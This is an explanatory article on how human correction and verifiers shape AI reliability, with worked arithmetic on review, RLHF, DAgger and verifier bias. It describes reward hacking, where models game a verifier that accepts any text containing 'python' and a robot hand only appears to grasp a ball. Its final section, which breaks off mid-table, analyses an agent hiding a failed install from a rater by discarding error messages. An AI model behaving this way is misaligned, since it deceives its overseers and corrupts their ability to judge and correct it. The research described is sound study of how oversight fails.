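# Human-in-the-loop correction of AI systems: when it makes them reliable and how the overseer's own knowledge limits it

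## What human correction is and why it is expected to produce reliable systems

In human-in-the-loop correction, people check what an AI system produces and change it, reject it or rate it. Radiologists check the findings of image-reading software, judges and social workers weigh computer-generated risk scores, and programmers approve or refuse commands before a coding agent runs them. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites a review by Ben Green of 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which call for human discretion or for limits on fully automated decisions. People usually expect a system corrected this way to make fewer mistakes over time, but whether it does depends a good deal on what the person correcting it can see, knows and believes.

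The phrase "human in the loop" covers two jobs, taking part in a system's decisions and helping to train it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use it only for an individual involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also include people who label data or give feedback. They point out that the two jobs have merged, because a user who checks and approves an agent's action to prevent harm may also be supplying data for its next round of training.

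### One correction, two effects

Suppose a hospital uses a model (a program that has learned from examples) to sort head scans into "bleed" and "no bleed". A radiologist is the overseer, the person who reviews an AI system's outputs or actions and can reject, change or rate them. The model labels one scan "no bleed", but the radiologist spots a faint bleed and changes the label, so the patient gets the right treatment. This is an override, a correction that changes one output and does not by itself change the system. When another scan with the same kind of bleed arrives the next week, the model makes the same mistake.

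If the hospital keeps the corrected label and the developer retrains the model on it, along with a few thousand others, the correction becomes training feedback, meaning labels, ratings or corrected outputs that developers use to update the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. In its terms, a radiologist who fixes the report for one patient performs real-time oversight, while a designer who watches the model's behaviour over many cases and eventually retrains it performs systemic oversight.

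A mistaken training label can also do more harm than a mistaken override, which harms one patient. The label can change how the model reads similar scans in hospitals whose radiologists never saw the original.

Reliability here means a low rate of error against ground truth, the correct answer as established independently of both the AI and the overseer. For a head scan, ground truth might come from surgery or from a second scan the next day. Counting overrides is much easier, but it measures the AI's agreement with the overseer, not its reliability. If the model and the radiologist both miss the same faint bleeds, the radiologist has no reason to override the model, the log records no disagreement, and patients go home with undetected bleeds. Mitchell and colleagues treat a falling rate of disagreement as a possible warning sign, because the reviewer may have started to defer to a system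 that has not improved. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a study of whether AI saves time, proposes a stricter measure in which an independent auditor examines finished work without knowing which pieces were done with AI.

### The argument in four premises

The case for human correction has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The overseer sees the error. The wrong output, and the evidence that would expose it, reach a person.
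2. The overseer recognises it as an error and knows the right answer.
3. The overseer acts on that knowledge and makes the correction.
4. The system learns the right lesson from the correction.

Therefore errors fall with each round, and the system becomes reliable.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. If the hospital's software forwards only scans marked "bleed", the radiologist never sees the bleeds the model missed. A radiologist can also look at a bleed and misjudge it, or doubt the model's answer but let it pass at the end of a shift with forty scans still waiting. And if most of the corrected scans used for retraining come from one old scanner, the model may learn to answer "bleed" whenever an image has that scanner's grain.

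Sterz and colleagues draw on philosophy and psychology to reach something close to the first three premises. They argue that oversight works when the overseer has epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of the remedy), causal power (a real ability to change the outcome), self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers seeing and recognising, and the other conditions bear on acting. All four concern the person. The account does not cover how a correction affects the system, but improvement over time depends on the system learning from corrections. Without that learning, overseers can at most keep making repairs at a steady rate.

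People find the argument convincing partly because its premises are true. Machines are better at repetitive work and humans are better at reading complex situations, so a pairing should have both strengths. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the MABA-MABA trap, after "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They object to the "slap a human in it" approach because the pairing also creates new faults, such as bungled handovers and confusing displays.

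The other reason people expect human correction to work is that feedback works elsewhere. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. It works without any information about why the room got cold. Boyd's Stanford engineering lecture *Feedback control systems* gives the example of a heater that should bring a metal plate to 150°F. If the heater runs at a fixed power and the surroundings are 5 degrees colder than the engineer assumed, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold. With a sensor and a controller that changes the power by 10 watts for each degree of error, the shortfall drops to under half a degree. People hope human correction will work in a similar way, so that the overseer only has to notice when the AI's output is wrong and doesn't have to understand the AI.

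But a thermostat with a faulty thermometer steadily holds the wrong temperature. By Boyd's equations, a sensor that reads 5 degrees too high would pull the plate about 4.5 degrees below target, while the heater without a sensor would be unaffected. Strengthening the correction reduces the effect of outside disturbances but passes on more of the sensor's error. In human correction, the overseer plays the role of the thermometer, and may in turn depend on other instruments. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, as Crootof and colleagues recount, a display showed a valve as closed when it was open, no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, and the staff took actions that uncovered it.

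### The arithmetic of a single review

If we set learning aside, three numbers determine whether one pass of review lowers the error rate. The first is the AI's error rate, q. The second is the catch rate, c, which is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer finds and corrects. The third is the wrongful override rate, w, which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer changes to wrong ones. The errors that remain after review are the AI's mistakes that the overseer did not correct and the correct outputs that the overseer changed to wrong ones.

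final error = q(1 − c) + (1 − q)w

Without the review, the error rate is q, so the review helps only if qc is larger than (1 − q)w, that is, if the overseer fixes more errors than they introduce.

The catch rate bundles the first three premises together. An overseer who sees 90% of the errors, recognises 80% of those and acts on 70% of the ones recognised has a catch rate of about 50%, although no single step looks bad. Suppose the radiologist has that catch rate and wrongly overrides 2% of correct answers. For 10,000 scans the results are:

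| AI error rate | AI errors | Errors put right | Correct answers spoiled | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 6.8% |
| 3.8% (break-even) | 385 | 192 | 192 | 3.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 2.5% |

The radiologist is equally skilled in every row. With the weaker AI, the review removes about a third of the errors. With the better AI, the review more than doubles the errors, because there are few left to catch and many more correct answers to wrongly change. Even if the AI never erred, the final error rate at this hospital would be 2% after review. As an AI improves, an overseer of fixed skill can therefore go from removing errors to adding them without anyone in the reading room noticing a change.

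*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) applies the same accounting to AI models that correct other AI models. Three models answered 150 competition mathematics questions, and a second model's answer replaced the first model's when enough of the second model's answers agreed. When the second model was more accurate than the first, it fixed up to 9 answers per 100 and always fixed more answers than it made wrong. When it was less accurate and the agreement rule was loose, it made more answers wrong than it fixed, though the net loss was at most 1.2 percentage points, small enough to be chance. The pattern looks similar for people. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey of over a hundred studies in which human-AI combinations lost performance where the AI outperformed the humans and gained where it did not.

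An overseer's catch rate and wrongful override rate need not stay fixed. A radiologist who learns that the model has improved, for example, could override it less often. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to overseers, separates two things that a single accuracy score combines. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell a flawed output from a sound one, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting an output. An overseer who becomes more suspicious lowers the criterion without becoming more sensitive, so both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate rise. In the textbook version of the theory, where the evidence for sound and flawed outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, a radiologist who goes from catching 50% of errors to catching 70% by lowering the criterion also goes from spoiling 2% of correct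 answers to spoiling about 6.3%. This raises the final error rate from 6.8% to 8.7% if the AI errs 10% of the time, but lowers it from 16.4% to 13.4% if the AI errs 30% of the time.

The objection is right that an overseer who knew the AI's error rate could always set the bar for overriding high enough to do no harm, if only by never overriding. But the overseer must know the error rate on the kind of case at hand, and either overestimating or underestimating it does harm. Lijo tested the effect of a false belief on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting system erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows how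 a belief about the AI can affect the catch rate.

The catch rate may also fall without any change of belief. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and errors are rare when the AI is good. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion when other available evidence contradicts it, also lowers the catch rate. If the radiologist's catch rate falls to 30%, the break-even point rises from 3.8% to about 6.3%. Because checking takes time, even a reviewer who never spoils a correct answer should stop checking below some error rate in Lijo's model. That rate is about 0.85% if a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and a missed defect takes up ten hours.

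One practical answer is to have people review only the ambiguous cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) lets the software decide cases where its confidence is very high or very low and sends the rest to people. Suppose the AI with 1% error passes on its 1,000 most doubtful scans out of 10,000, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. The error rate among these scans is 6%, which is above break-even. The radiologist fixes 30 errors and creates about 19. Including the 40 errors in the scans no one reviewed, 89 remain, compared with 248 if the radiologist had reviewed everything. The gain over the AI's original 100 errors is modest, and it depends on the confidence scores being low where the errors are.

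### When corrections become training data

When corrections are used to train a model, the overseer's mistakes can affect cases the overseer never reviewed. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a rater two answers and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The usual formula, Bradley–Terry, converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, a rater prefers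 the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. In this procedure, information about which answers are correct comes only from what the raters know. Developers now combine RLHF with training on problems whose answers a program can check, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes human preferences as still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

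Noise is error that varies at random and averages out, such as when one rater clicks the wrong button and another misreads a sentence. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of 321,600 human comparisons, are noisy, against under 4% in another set, HelpSteer. If raters err independently 39% of the time on some comparison, a majority vote of 101 raters still picks the right answer about 99 times in 100. Pure noise at that rate can therefore be corrected by collecting more labels, which mostly costs money. Real label errors are harder to average out, since raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts than on easy ones.

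Bias is error in a consistent direction, so it does not average out. Suppose 61% of radiologists learned from the same textbook to read a certain harmless calcification as a bleed. A majority vote among 101 of them would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and a larger panel would be wrong even more often. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for reward models: independent shifts in judgement that centre on a stable preference average out as the data grow, while persistent shifts in one direction can remain in the learned reward. They propose that strain on raters who work under distressing conditions is a source of bias, but this is so far a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. They also cite firmer evidence of a different bias, from an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters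 tend to prefer responses that match the user's own views. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a similar problem in everyday oversight, where a tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently, developers count the approval as success, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. More rounds of feedback from the same overseer would not correct this, because every round would have the same bias.

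## What repeated correction converges to

Even if the system trains on every correction, its errors keep falling only if it learns the right lesson from each one. The most favourable evidence that systems can do this comes from robots and game-playing programs that learn by copying an expert.

### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

In imitation learning, a program learns to act from recordings of an expert's actions. Suppose an expert steers a kart around a race track, and the program learns which way to steer for each picture on the screen. The expert drives well, so nearly all the recorded pictures show the kart near the middle of the track. When the program steers slightly wrong, the kart drifts towards the edge and the screen shows a picture unlike any in the recordings. The program is then more likely to steer wrong again, and the errors compound.

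Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, with a cost between 0 and 1 for each step. Let ε be the share of steps on which the program departs from the expert, in the situations that the expert gets into. The worst case is then:

program's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

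The square arises because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most about Tε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. In a run of T = 100 steps with an error rate ε of 1%, the number of added failures can reach 100, which means failing at every step.

Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the situations that the program itself reaches. The program first learns from the expert's own laps. Then the program drives, and for each picture that comes up the expert supplies the steering they would have chosen. These examples join the old ones, the program trains again on the whole collection, and the next lap begins. Over the rounds, the collection fills with examples of how to get back from the edge of the track. The worst case becomes:

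program's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε is roughly the program's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a couple of steps, u is about 2, and the same 100-step run adds about 2 plus the constant, rather than the 100 it could add before. If the expert can't recover from some wrong actions, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

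Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A program that learned only from the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar. A program trained using DAgger, with one lap of corrections per round, almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

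Later theory has narrowed the gap between the two bounds. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain copying with a different training objective can also keep the program's shortfall relative to the expert proportional to T, if the program applies one rule throughout the task and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. They also showed that, without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert while the program practises can do better in general. They still think such methods probably help in practice in ways that existing theory is too coarse to capture.

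Recent work on robots supports that view, though the samples are small. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot trained on human demonstrations got an average of 6.82% of the way through two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket. That rose to 50.68% after one round of human correction and 79.77% after two. Each round took the robot further into the task, where it met new failures for people to correct. In *Recova* (2026), people had to take over from a robot drawing mahjong tiles in seven of eight episodes in the first round of correction, and in none of seven in the fourth.

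In all these tasks, anyone watching can tell whether the kart has fallen or the box is folded. DAgger depends on this kind of knowledge because its guarantee compares the program with the expert, not with ground truth. If the expert makes ten mistakes per run, a program that copies the expert perfectly also makes ten. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that DAgger cannot filter out the teacher's own errors. DAgger also requires the expert to judge each action immediately, but in a long task with software tools, an agent's mistake may become apparent only at the end.

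In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what a learner picks up from a flawed teacher. A small student language model wrote its own answers, and a larger teacher model graded every word fragment. The researchers had trained the teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, a mistake the students almost never made. The students' rate of this mistake rose by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps when the training objective pulled them towards the teacher's own choice at each point, but by less than 0.05 points when the objective mainly adjusted what they already tended to write.

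The second objective gave only partial protection. When Li and colleagues trained one student model for five times as long, it came to make the mistake as often as the teacher in three of eight runs. Versions of that student that already made the mistake in about one output in a thousand picked it up within the original 42 steps. Both objectives reach their optimum when the student matches the teacher exactly, including its mistakes, so the choice between them affects how soon a student inherits an error more than whether it eventually does.

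### When the overseer's standard moves

A loop like DAgger also needs the expert to answer consistently. Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022), in *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, built a system for a task where people's answers turned out to vary widely. 3D artists often need to reduce the number of polygons (the small flat faces of a 3D model) without spoiling how the model looks. The system produced four simplified versions of a model, and an artist rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent) or skipped it. The system then used the ratings to choose settings for the next four.

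Two professional artists used the system in their daily work for three months. In 415 of 549 sequences, they stopped at the first set of versions. In the other 134, they went through about four rounds of improvement on average, and once 23, but only 16 of these sequences (12%) ended with a result that satisfied them.

In a follow-up lab study, 20 people each worked through ten sequences of up to 11 rounds. They were satisfied at the end of 97 of the 200 sequences. If the loop had been converging, ratings should have climbed from round to round, but the average rating rose significantly in only four of the 79 sequences long enough to test for a trend.

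Interviews with the artists suggest some reasons. One artist had given two identical models a 4 and a 1 in the same round. He said he tended to give one model a terrible rating each time and sometimes changed his objective partway through, for example to favour appearance over a low polygon count. The other artist gave a 5 to a wheel with broken geometry on its back because he had seen it only from the front.

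The software treated every rating as a reflection of one stable preference. If an artist changes objective in round five, the ratings from the first four rounds become misleading. Collecting more ratings would reduce noise, but it doesn't fix this problem.

Ou and colleagues did not test another algorithm or feed the system simulated ratings with a known amount of noise, so their study can't separate the effects of the raters' inconsistency from those of weaknesses in the software. Only two people took part in the field study, and 16 of the 20 in the lab had no experience of 3D modelling. There was also no ground truth for a good model, so the failure rates measure dissatisfaction. Still, the study shows that a loop can run for many rounds with a willing expert without reaching a satisfactory result.

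### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Researchers can study the effect of mistaken feedback more precisely by training models on problems with known answers. A verifier is the person, model or program that accepts or rejects outputs during training. In one common method, a language model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely.

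*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theory of what happens if the verifier's mistakes are random. The outcome depends on one number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If J is above zero, wrong answers die out and noise only slows the process. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. A verifier that accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, so the model learns at roughly 30% of the speed it would with a perfect verifier but converges to the same result.

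Repeated correction can improve a model even when many of the corrections are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 5% to 72% even though the experimenters had reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions. With clean verdicts it reached 76%. The tolerance varies between models, and a different one collapsed when they reversed 30%.

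Consistent mistakes can have different effects. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that was exact except for one planted flaw. When the verifier wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid the format and reached nearly the same accuracy a little later. When it accepted any answer close to the right one, the models learned to give approximate answers. Within about 50 steps almost every attempt earned full marks, so the models had little left to learn from and stopped improving.

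The worst case was a verifier that accepted anything containing the word "python". The models learned to write text that looked like code and end it with a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. At the start of training, the flaw caused very few wrong verdicts because the models seldom wrote the word. An audit before training would therefore have rated the verifier as nearly perfect.

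In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues found that accepting errors on only one side of the right answer could lead to collapse. Accepting errors on both sides produced more wrong verdicts but led only to a plateau. The direction of an overseer's mistakes can therefore matter more than their number.

### Convergence to the overseer's beliefs

An overseer may also hold steadily to a standard that is slightly off. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out where repeated correction leads in that case, in a setting simple enough for exact proofs. Their model is linear regression:

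y = xᵀθ* + noise

Each data point has a list of features x and an outcome y. For a house, the features might be floor area and age, and the outcome might be the price. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and θ* is the true list of weights, which the model has to estimate.

The model first makes an estimate from a limited set of real data. It uses this estimate to generate artificial data points, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model makes a new estimate from the accepted points alone. Then the cycle repeats. A company does something similar when it asks raters to approve or reject a model's outputs and retrains the model on the approved ones.

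Yi and colleagues represent the verifier's beliefs as a ball, which contains every list of weights within a distance r of a centre θc. The centre is in effect the verifier's best guess, and r is how far from it the verifier thinks the truth could lie. They assume that the true weights do lie inside the ball, so the verifier's beliefs are imprecise without ruling out the truth. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias. The verifier accepts a data point if:

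|y − xᵀθc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

The left side is the gap between the outcome and the centre's prediction. The right side is the tolerance, where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the features and σc allows for ordinary noise. The verifier only has to answer yes or no and need not be able to state θc or r, much as a radiologist can reject a report without being able to write down the rule behind the decision.

A single round of this trades variance for bias. An estimate from a small amount of real data is erratic, and a different sample would have given a different answer. The verifier throws out artificial points that stray far from its beliefs, which steadies the estimate but also pulls it towards θc. With one weight, n₀ real data points and a very large number of accepted artificial ones, the squared error (in units of the noise variance) changes from 1/n₀ to approximately:

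m₁² + m₂²/n₀

Here m₁ is how far the verifier's filtering would shift the average accepted point if the model already had the right answer. The other quantity, m₂, is the share of the variance among the points that remains after filtering, and it is always below 1. (The formula leaves out a small term for skewness.)

With 100 real data points and an m₂ of 0.5, a verifier with no bias cuts the squared error from 0.01 to 0.0025. If the bias m₁ is 0.05, the error still falls, to 0.005. If m₁ is 0.1, the error rises to 0.0125, which is worse than using no verifier. With 10,000 real data points, the squared error starts at 0.0001, and even an m₁ of 0.01 makes it worse. The better the model already is, the more accurate the verifier must be to improve it. For example, a radiologist whose corrections help a weak scan reader can make a strong one worse.

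Over many rounds the starting data matter less and less, and the verifier's beliefs take over. Theorem 4.1 of Yi and colleagues states that, for a suitably designed loop:

E‖θₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θc‖² + sampling noise

In this formula, θ₀ is the first estimate, θₖ is the estimate after k rounds, E is the average over random samples, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted points keeps growing each round, the sampling noise shrinks to zero, and the distance to the verifier's centre then does too. The true weights θ* do not appear in the formula.

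To see why, suppose the model estimates a single quantity and the verifier accepts any value between a lower and an upper limit. If the estimate is below the midpoint, more of the values it generates fall under the lower limit than over the upper one. Rejecting the values outside the limits raises the average of the rest, so the next estimate is nearer the midpoint. This continues until the estimate reaches the midpoint, where the verifier rejects equal numbers on both sides. A stricter verifier speeds up this process but doesn't change the final estimate.

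If the verifier rejects only values that are too high, the range it accepts has no midpoint, and Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate drifts downwards without limit. The collapse that Egashira and colleagues saw with one-sided errors may have a similar cause.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 9, and there is no noise. Suppose also that the gap between the estimate and the centre halves each round.

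| Round | Estimate, starting at 6 | Distance from truth | Estimate, starting at 10.5 | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 8.25 | 1.75 | 9.38 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 8.63 | 1.38 | 9.19 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 8.81 | 1.19 | 9.09 | 0.91 |
| Limit | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The model that starts at 6 improves every round until it settles 1 away from the truth. The model that starts at 10.5 improves once, to 9.75, and then gets steadily worse until it is twice as far from the truth as when it began. The verifier would judge both models to be improving in every round, because both keep getting closer to 9. Stopping the second model after one round would give the best result, but only someone who knew the true value could tell when to stop. Even if the verifier accepted anything from 7.5 to 10.5, a range that includes the true value, the loop would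 still move away from it.

Yi and colleagues tested the theory in three settings. In simulated regressions, one round of filtering helped when the verifier's bias was small and hurt when it was large. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimate converged to the verifier's centre.

In the second setting, a small image generator learned to produce handwritten digits from only 500 real images. The verifier was a neural network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and in each round the generator retrained on the 10% of its images that the verifier rated most real. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Verifiers that had seen fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with the weakest, the generator leveled off early or got worse.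 When the generator had already learned from all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved its score, which fits the one-round arithmetic.

A second measure of the digit generator, how well it accounts for real images it was not trained on, behaved more like the model that starts at 10.5. It improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, against 92 for the generator trained on all the real images (lower is again better). The digits kept getting sharper throughout. Yi and colleagues attribute the difference to the verifier, which favoured crisp-looking images and disproportionately rejected the kinds of digit that were hard for the generator to make.

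In the third setting, a small language model wrote news summaries and, in each round, retrained on the one-eighth that shared the most words with human-written reference summaries. Its test score rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds, while the score of a model without filtering fluctuated around its starting point. This is weaker evidence for the theorem because the verifier and the test used the same measure of word overlap, so a difference between their standards cannot explain why the score levelled off.

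The verifiers in these experiments were a formula, a neural network and a word count, not people. Yi and colleagues intend the theory to cover human verifiers too, but it models the verifier as a fixed ball, and people are less fixed than that. They can change their minds, as the 3D artists did, and then the loop follows a moving centre. They can also learn, which may move the centre towards the truth. And they can often supply the right answer when they reject an output. The proofs also assume a single true answer and a loop that uses real data only at the start. Fresh ground truth in later rounds would pull the estimate back towards θ*.

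### Errors that the verifier accepts

A correction loop can also stall because some errors go unflagged, even if nobody's beliefs bias the corrections. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a common way to save money on AI, in which a cheap model answers every question and a stronger model checks the answers. When the checker rejects an answer, a strong model writes a replacement, which goes to the user and also becomes training data for the cheap model. This training is meant to help the cheap model make fewer mistakes each round and need less help.

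At the start, the cheap model has an error rate of q₀ and the verifier has a blind-spot rate of β₀, which is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. If every replacement is correct, the blind-spot rate is 100% minus the catch rate.

Suppose the cheap model gets 2,000 of 10,000 questions wrong, and the verifier accepts 40% of those wrong answers. It rejects 1,200 and lets 800 through. Assume for simplicity that the verifier never rejects a right answer, that the replacements are always right, and that each round of training removes half the errors the verifier can detect.

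| Round | Cheap model's wrong answers | Rejected and replaced | Accepted by mistake | Error rate for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 8% |
| 1 | 1,400 | 600 | 800 | 8% |
| 2 | 1,100 | 300 | 800 | 8% |
| 3 | 950 | 150 | 800 | 8% |
| Limit | 800 | 0 | 800 | 8% |

The cheap model's error rate falls from 20% to a floor of q₀β₀, which here is 20% × 40% = 8%, and the company eventually stops paying for replacements. Users still get as many errors as they did at the start, because the 800 errors that reached them then never became training data.

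Learning to fix one mistake can also fix others, so the true floor may be lower. If training removes one hidden error for every four detectable ones, the 800 hidden errors fall to 500 and users see a 5% error rate. Rajput and colleagues found a large effect like this in a simulation, where the formula gave 33% but the error rate settled at 25%. When they also trained the simulated model on answers the verifier had accepted, the rate settled higher, at 30%, because some of the model's mistakes now served as examples of correct answers. The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, but a floor of some size was almost bound to appear because they had built a permanent blind spot into the verifier.

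Rajput and colleagues also measured blind spots in real language models. With one fixed verifier and school-level mathematics problems, the blind-spot rate was 0.12 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 0.55 for one with 14 billion. They attribute the increase to more capable models making subtler and more convincing errors. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern from another study, in which the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model that wrote them got stronger.

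A stronger model can have a higher blind-spot rate and still let fewer errors through, because it makes fewer errors in the first place. If a model errs 60% of the time and the verifier's blind-spot rate is 0.12, about 7% of its answers contain errors that the verifier misses. For a model that errs 8% of the time with a blind-spot rate of 0.55, the figure is about 4%. But the errors the second model still makes are much harder to find, so correction from the same verifier removes a smaller share of them.

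A better verifier misses fewer errors but also rejects some correct answers. On harder problems, moving from a cheap verifier to a strong one cut the blind-spot rate from 0.42 to about 0.05. But the strong verifier rejected 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong. These figures imply that it rejected about one in seven correct answers.

The most worrying result is that corrections can make such a system worse without any measure inside the loop showing it to the operator. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter cheap model, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% throughout, while the true error rate for users ranged from 14% to 32%. A copy of the cheap model that received no training stayed near 13%. The verifier's estimate left out the errors it had accepted as correct. Similarly, a hospital that counts how often its radiologists overrule the software will miss the software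 errors that they accept.

The training made the model worse because it learned only from the hardest questions, with answers in another model's style. Eventually it could no longer produce answers in the expected format. Rajput and colleagues tried several teachers, but the loop did not improve the cheap model with any of them. DAgger avoids such a narrow training set by including everything the learner encounters, even what it already does well. Still, learning from corrections alone does not always fail. In *Pixel-UMI*, robots that trained only on the moments when people intervened reached 69.77% task progress after two rounds, ten points less than robots that trained on whole attempts.

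Because no real model improved in the loop, Rajput and colleagues never observed the floor in one, and q₀β₀ is a derived result that only the simulation supports. They ran each training experiment once, so another run might have gone differently, although chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 3% and 14%. Their verifiers were all language models, and human blind spots may differ in size and kind.

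Some evidence suggests that hidden errors can persist even when a training method works. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed models that learned to program from automatic tests with gaps. The theory of random mistakes predicts that wrongly accepted programs should disappear, since the tests still told right from wrong on average. Their share fell slightly in one of three model families but stayed flat in the other two, even when training lasted twice as long. Close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to ones with real bugs, and these were concentrated in tasks that a reviewer could have picked out in advance.

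## When the overseer misjudges what the system did

Some errors get past an overseer because they look like successes. In 2017, Amodei, Christiano and Ray at OpenAI used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes how raters watching videos of the hand sometimes thought it was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They approved these attempts, so the training rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

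The raters knew what a grasp was, but the video did not show them the gap between the hand and the ball. An overseer with a complete view can still be wrong about how the world works, and might stop a robot from crossing ice that would have held it. When an answer is hard to check, overseers can also judge it by how fluent it is or whether it agrees with them. Each of these failures breaks either the premise that the overseer sees the error or the premise that the overseer recognises it, but the remedies differ.

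### Seeing only part of what happened

The standard theory of RLHF assumes that raters see everything the system does. If they do, and if they choose between courses of events according to the Bradley–Terry formula, then enough comparisons reveal how much they value each one, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens without that assumption. In their model, the rater sees only an observation, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief about what could have produced it. The rater then scores the average of the possibilities:

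apparent value = sum over possible courses of events of (rater's belief that it happened × its true value)

Ordinary RLHF trains the system to maximise this apparent value, however many comparisons the rater makes.

In one example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that lets programs compute on the graphics card. Success adds 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages, but a failure hidden this way loses 6 points. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation.

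Suppose that CUDA installs half the time, and that the rater thinks a log with no mention of CUDA has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. Installing only the driver is worth 1, and installing the driver while hiding a CUDA failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the rater scores such a log at the average, −2. A log that shows the failure scores 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks 2 points better to the rater than reporting it, although it is 1 point worse.

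The table gives the average value of each policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) in this case. It also covers a case where CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a failure was hidden if the log doesn't mention CUDA.

| Policy | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
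| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
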